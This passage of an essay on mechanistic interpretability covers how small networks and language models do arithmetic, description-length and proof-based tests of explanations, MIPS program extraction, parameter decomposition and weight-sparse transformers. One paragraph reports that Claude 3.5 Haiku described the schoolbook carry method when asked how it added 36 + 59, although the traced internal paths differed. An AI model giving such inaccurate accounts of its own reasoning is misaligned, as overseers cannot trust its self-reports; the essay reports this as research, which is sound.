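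They tested their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, with less calculation than running the network on every pair. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S5 networks, but not for the rest. They got no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This suggests that those accounts left out something the networks' accuracy depends on, although a failed proof can't show that an account is false.

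Representations remain important in later theory. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) includes experiments on a group of 21 elements. The group's simplest representations depend on only part of each element, so the networks have to learn three-by-three matrices.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text along with many other things, so there is less reason to expect a single neat method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that several models use a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises the types of heuristic they found. One neuron might be active when the result falls in a certain range, another when a number leaves a certain remainder, and another when the two numbers are identical. Each neuron promotes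 the answers that fit its condition, and the right answer gets the most support.

Nikankin and colleagues also ablated the neurons whose heuristics applied to a particular sum, which harmed the model's answer more than ablating other important neurons did. This is better evidence than a general loss of arithmetic ability would be, because it tests whether the neurons' labels predict which sums an ablation will affect most.

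Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to say the opposite in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters each represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. When they replaced a model's activations for a number with the corresponding point on the fitted helix, the replacement kept much of their causal effect. They proposed that the models use a version of the Clock to combine two helices.

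Kantamneni and Tegmark have stronger evidence for the helix than for the Clock. They could not work out exactly how the models turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and in small networks, more than one calculation can produce a circular representation of the sum. The helix is also compatible with the heuristics, because a neuron that reads the circle of period 10 can respond to a last digit, and one that reads the line can respond to a range. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described may therefore use the variables that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

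Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar combination in the sum 36 + 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the rough estimate is "between 88 and 97", for instance, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95. (The tracing relied on a replacement model, which may take a different route from the original.)

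When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This did not match the paths they had traced. The model was trained on many explanations of how people add, and it can repeat one without using that method. Its description is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm. Interventions have not established a carry in language models either. *Parasite Features* could make one seem to appear in Llama-3.1-8B, but the same method also produced apparent carries of absurd sizes.

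### Is a collection of heuristics a program?

If an algorithm is a set of variables with rules for computing each from the others, a collection of heuristics is an algorithm. Its variables record whether each heuristic's condition holds, and its final rule adds up the support for each answer. The networks for modular addition work in much the same way, since each frequency supports several candidates and the network picks the one with the most total support. The difference is one of degree, as these networks have only a handful of frequencies while a language model has many heuristics.

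People who deny that heuristics are an algorithm usually take "algorithm" to mean a general procedure. The addition method taught in school works for numbers of any length, while a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers. Someone who says that a model "has learned to add" may mean that it has such a general procedure, which tests on two-digit sums can't establish.

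Mistakes can help to separate the two accounts. A model that uses the school method but forgets to carry would answer 36 + 59 with 85. It would not make this mistake on 31 + 42, which needs no carry. A model that combines a last digit with a rough estimate could be ten too low or too high on either sum, answering 85 or 105 to the first and 63 or 83 to the second. Researchers could look for these patterns without intervening on the model, but they would need enough errors, and models that are good at arithmetic make few.

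## Can a short description or a proof settle what the program is?

A set of heuristics that covers every two-digit sum takes much longer to write down than the method taught in schools, even if both give the same answers. Some researchers think length can help decide between rival explanations. They propose that a program found in a network is genuine if it accounts for the network and is shorter to write down than the weights.

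### Counting bits

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle prefers the explanation with the smallest total:

total length = bits to state the explanation + bits to state what it leaves unexplained

*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) points out that an explanation's complexity and its fit are measured in the same units, so we can weigh them directly against each other.

For a network that adds modulo 113, a table of its answers to all 12,769 pairs needs about 87,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" needs perhaps 100. If the network gets 100 pairs wrong, each error adds about 20 bits to record the pair and the network's answer. The rule and these corrections then need about 2,100 bits in total, still far fewer than the table.

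Dennett used this kind of compression to define real patterns, and it has the same weakness here. The rule describes only the answers, so it would be the same for a Clock network and a Pizza network that make no errors. To learn how a network reaches its answers, we have to explain something about its internals.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, has a version of the idea that starts from the mechanism. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) takes a network as given and asks how surprising its behaviour still is once we have an explanation:

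total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves each have seven AND or OR gates and receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Each row of this table adds an observation to the row above:

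| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| How the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so specifying it takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces this to log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits to state and raises the chance of TRUE only to 78%. The last observation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 7 bits to state, one for each pair of gates. The OR of a statement and its negation is always TRUE, so specifying the outputs then takes no more bits.

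"The circuit always outputs TRUE" is a much shorter description of the outputs than 23 bits. But it doesn't explain why these gates behave that way, and the assumption that it's true would be just as surprising as the behaviour itself.

ARC made this circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to make the other, so it could be confident that there was no better explanation to find. Nobody can be that confident about a trained network. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, and looking for a better explanation only if the surprise is larger. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, unless another explanation has a lower total surprise.

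### Guaranteed accuracy

A mathematical proof is a stricter way to test whether an explanation accounts for a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%. The head copies what it attends to, and its attention to a number is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. Even in the list 50, 50, 50, 51, the largest number gets just over half the attention.

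The team then tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for each network. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the result can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation measures the length of the proof:

| Proof | What it relies on | Average guarantee | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running all 16.8 million lists | 99.92% | about 2^47 |
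| Cubic | Separating the routes through the network | 95.3% | about 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 70.2% | about 2^21 |

The cubic proof saves work by running the network only on lists with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on certain lists of this kind, its structure ensures that it is also right on related lists with four different numbers.

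Each proof in effect ablates whatever the explanation leaves out, using the values that would do the most damage, so nobody can improve the guarantee by choosing a convenient ablation, as they can with a circuit's faithfulness score. But the worst case can be far worse than anything the network does. In these networks, a single pattern accounts for nearly all the attention scores and is about 620 times stronger than the next. But the scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and approximating each matrix separately leaves small errors. When Gross and colleagues allowed for the worst way these errors could combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

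They call this *structureless* error, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. For example, 100 errors of 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 1 in size, but a proof that assumes nothing about the signs must allow for 10. If the right answer leads by 3, it will almost always win, but the proof can't guarantee it.

For this reason, ARC considers proofs too strict for large networks. It prefers *heuristic explanations*, in which parts of a network are assumed to be unrelated until someone finds a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, although nobody has proved it. ARC's heuristic estimate for the largest-number networks came much closer to their true accuracy than the short proofs did, but such an estimate can turn out to be wrong if someone later finds another connection.

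Even a perfect proof certifies only the network's behaviour, because the theorem is a lower bound on accuracy and doesn't specify an algorithm. The brute-force proof gives the best guarantee but doesn't explain how the network works. A short proof can be indirect evidence for an explanation, because it can give a good guarantee only if the weights have the structure it relies on. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Gross and colleagues found some support for this, as proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern gave better guarantees for networks whose scores were closer to a single pattern.

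A guarantee may be weak only because the proof is weak. One algebraic trick for adding bounds raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of calculation. Gross and colleagues had already interpreted the networks by the usual methods, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight.

### Turning a network into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to extract short programs automatically. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which carry a *hidden state*, a set of activations, from each item in a list to the next. MIPS does the following:

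1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. Re-express its hidden state in simpler coordinates.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate which state and output follow from each state and input, then find short formulas that reproduce the tables.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write code from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. A task counted as solved if the Python code always gave the right answer, so these scores don't show whether the code is the network's own program or a different program for the same task.

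Binary addition is a good case for checking this. The hidden states fell into four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program is:

new digit = carry XOR x XOR y

new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

The evidence for this carry is much better than for the one researchers looked for in Llama. MIPS built its table from the network's own hidden states. If we moved the hidden state from a "no carry" cluster to the matching "carry" cluster, the network should continue as the program predicts, provided small differences within a cluster don't matter. The code is therefore a good description of how the network gets from one step to the next.

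The program MIPS produces is less informative about what happens within a step. A small MLP computes each new state, and MIPS replaces the MLP with the shortest formula it finds for the same input-output table. MIPS would produce the same line of code whether the MLP computed "carry XOR x XOR y" by counting ones or in some other way. There are also 24 ways to match four clusters to the four pairs of bits. All of them would pass the same interventions, and MIPS chooses the one that gives the shortest program.

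The choice of coordinates can greatly change a program's length. MIPS produced two programs from one network trained to add the last five numbers in a list. With the simplified hidden state, the program stores the five latest numbers and adds them. Without the simplification, it updates five variables using constants such as 190, 472 and 480. The shorter program is much easier to understand, but both describe the same process.

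Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that their binary-addition code works for numbers of any length. The proof covers only the code. The network's hidden state might drift slightly at each step, until the network no longer matches the code on a long enough input.

Many of the failures came from networks that solved their tasks perfectly. Some had noisy states that put a few wrong entries in the table, and others stored a continuous quantity instead of separate states. So a network can perform a task that has a short program without containing a clean version of that program.

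### Splitting up the weights

Description length can also guide a search through a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses *parameter decomposition*, which treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Matching the weights is a stricter requirement than matching the outputs, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

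A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works:

y1 = 2·x1 + x2

y2 = x1 + 2·x2

Suppose the only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can split the layer into two components:

| Component | Contribution to y1 | Contribution to y2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 | 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 |
| Q | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 |

Together, components P and Q give back the original weights. On the input (1, 1), Q contributes nothing and we can remove it; on (1, −1), we can remove P. But if the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), we would need both components every time, and one component for x1 and another for x2 would be better. The best decomposition of the same weights therefore depends on which inputs the network receives.

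Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including mechanisms spread over more than one layer. Their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a further version, VPD, was the first to decompose a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters.

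VPD tests whether supposedly unimportant components matter by searching for the most damaging way to remove them, wholly or partly and in any combination. Suppose two components add 1 and −1 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test might classify both as unimportant. VPD's search would find that removing only one changes the output, so both have to count as important.

The language model used about 10,000 components, of which only 205 on average mattered at each token. The explanation for each token is therefore short, but it leaves a lot unexplained. With all the components present, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. This fell to between 8% and 12% of training when only the components that VPD marked as important were kept. The decomposition also failed under a long enough search for damaging removals. Bushnaq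 and colleagues describe it as not at all robust at 160 search steps, though they argue that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits up the weights differently from VPD, basing its components on features in the activations. It reports higher scores than VPD on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

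Researchers can also train a network to have short circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to stay at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

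One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP produces one value that marks an opening quotation mark and another that records its type. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This suggested two ways to cause errors. A long nested list should look flat, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. A flat list should look nested if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. Both predictions were correct for the whole model, which is good evidence that it uses the average.

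The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. These models may use the same kind of average, but other mechanisms could also fail on long lists. For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. The bridges therefore provide directions that can control the ordinary model, but patches can do that without using the model's normal pathway.

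Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so this method can't produce sparse versions of the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. We would expect this if forcing weights to zero changes how a network computes, as well as making its computation easier to read.

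### Short in which language?

The length of an explanation depends on the language we write it in. A formula with cosines is short if cosine is a basic operation and long if we have to build it from logic gates. If we switch between two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest explanation can't change by more than the length of a program that translates between them. But that translator may take thousands of bits, so this limit doesn't help us choose between two explanations whose lengths differ by 50 bits.

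In the Boolean circuit, the final explanation is so much shorter than the others that a different way of counting bits would hardly matter. But the two explanations with totals of 107.25 and 107.17 bits would switch ranks if the pattern of NOT gates took one more bit to state. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues required each component to have a simple mathematical form, but some components still combined two unrelated computations. They added a penalty to discourage this but are not confident that it is the best measure of simplicity.

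Counting connections, as the sparse-circuit researchers do, is another choice of language. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, stating the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits. An ordinary network has a weight at every position, so stating the positions takes no bits.

Choosing the shortest explanation can also lead to the wrong circuit. In the network that copies x into neurons A and B, it can lead to {A}, which omits B. It leads to the complete circuit only if the explanation must also account for the weights or for interventions on B. In the exhaustive tests on small networks, sparse training was only weakly linked to having a single explanation.

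### Does training favour short programs?

We would have more reason to prefer short explanations if training itself favoured short programs. One hypothesis is that deep learning works because it approximates *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that weights every program consistent with the data, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. If so, a network trained on sums would tend to learn a short program for addition.

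Some of the best evidence that training can favour a short program over memorisation comes from grokking, in which a network trained on modular addition replaced its memorised answers with a compact general method. Large networks also often do well on new inputs even when they have enough weights to memorise all their training examples. Some theorems connect brevity with success on new data. One shows that if a short program generated the data without noise, then of the networks that fit the data, the one with the shortest description will probably do well on new examples. But ordinary training may not find that network.

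The hypothesis also has to be stronger than "networks learn programs", because any method that fits a function to data, even fitting a straight line, finds something we could write as a program. The evidence that training tends to produce *short* programs is mixed. In grokking, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, but a network with small weights doesn't necessarily have a short program. MIPS had to search for small networks, and OpenAI had to force weights to zero to get small circuits. The arithmetic heuristics in language models don't look like the shortest way to add, and Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

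Even the modular-addition networks did not learn the shortest Python program, which adds two numbers and takes the remainder in one line. A transformer has no built-in remainder operation, so a sum of cosines may be a short program for a transformer but a long one in Python.
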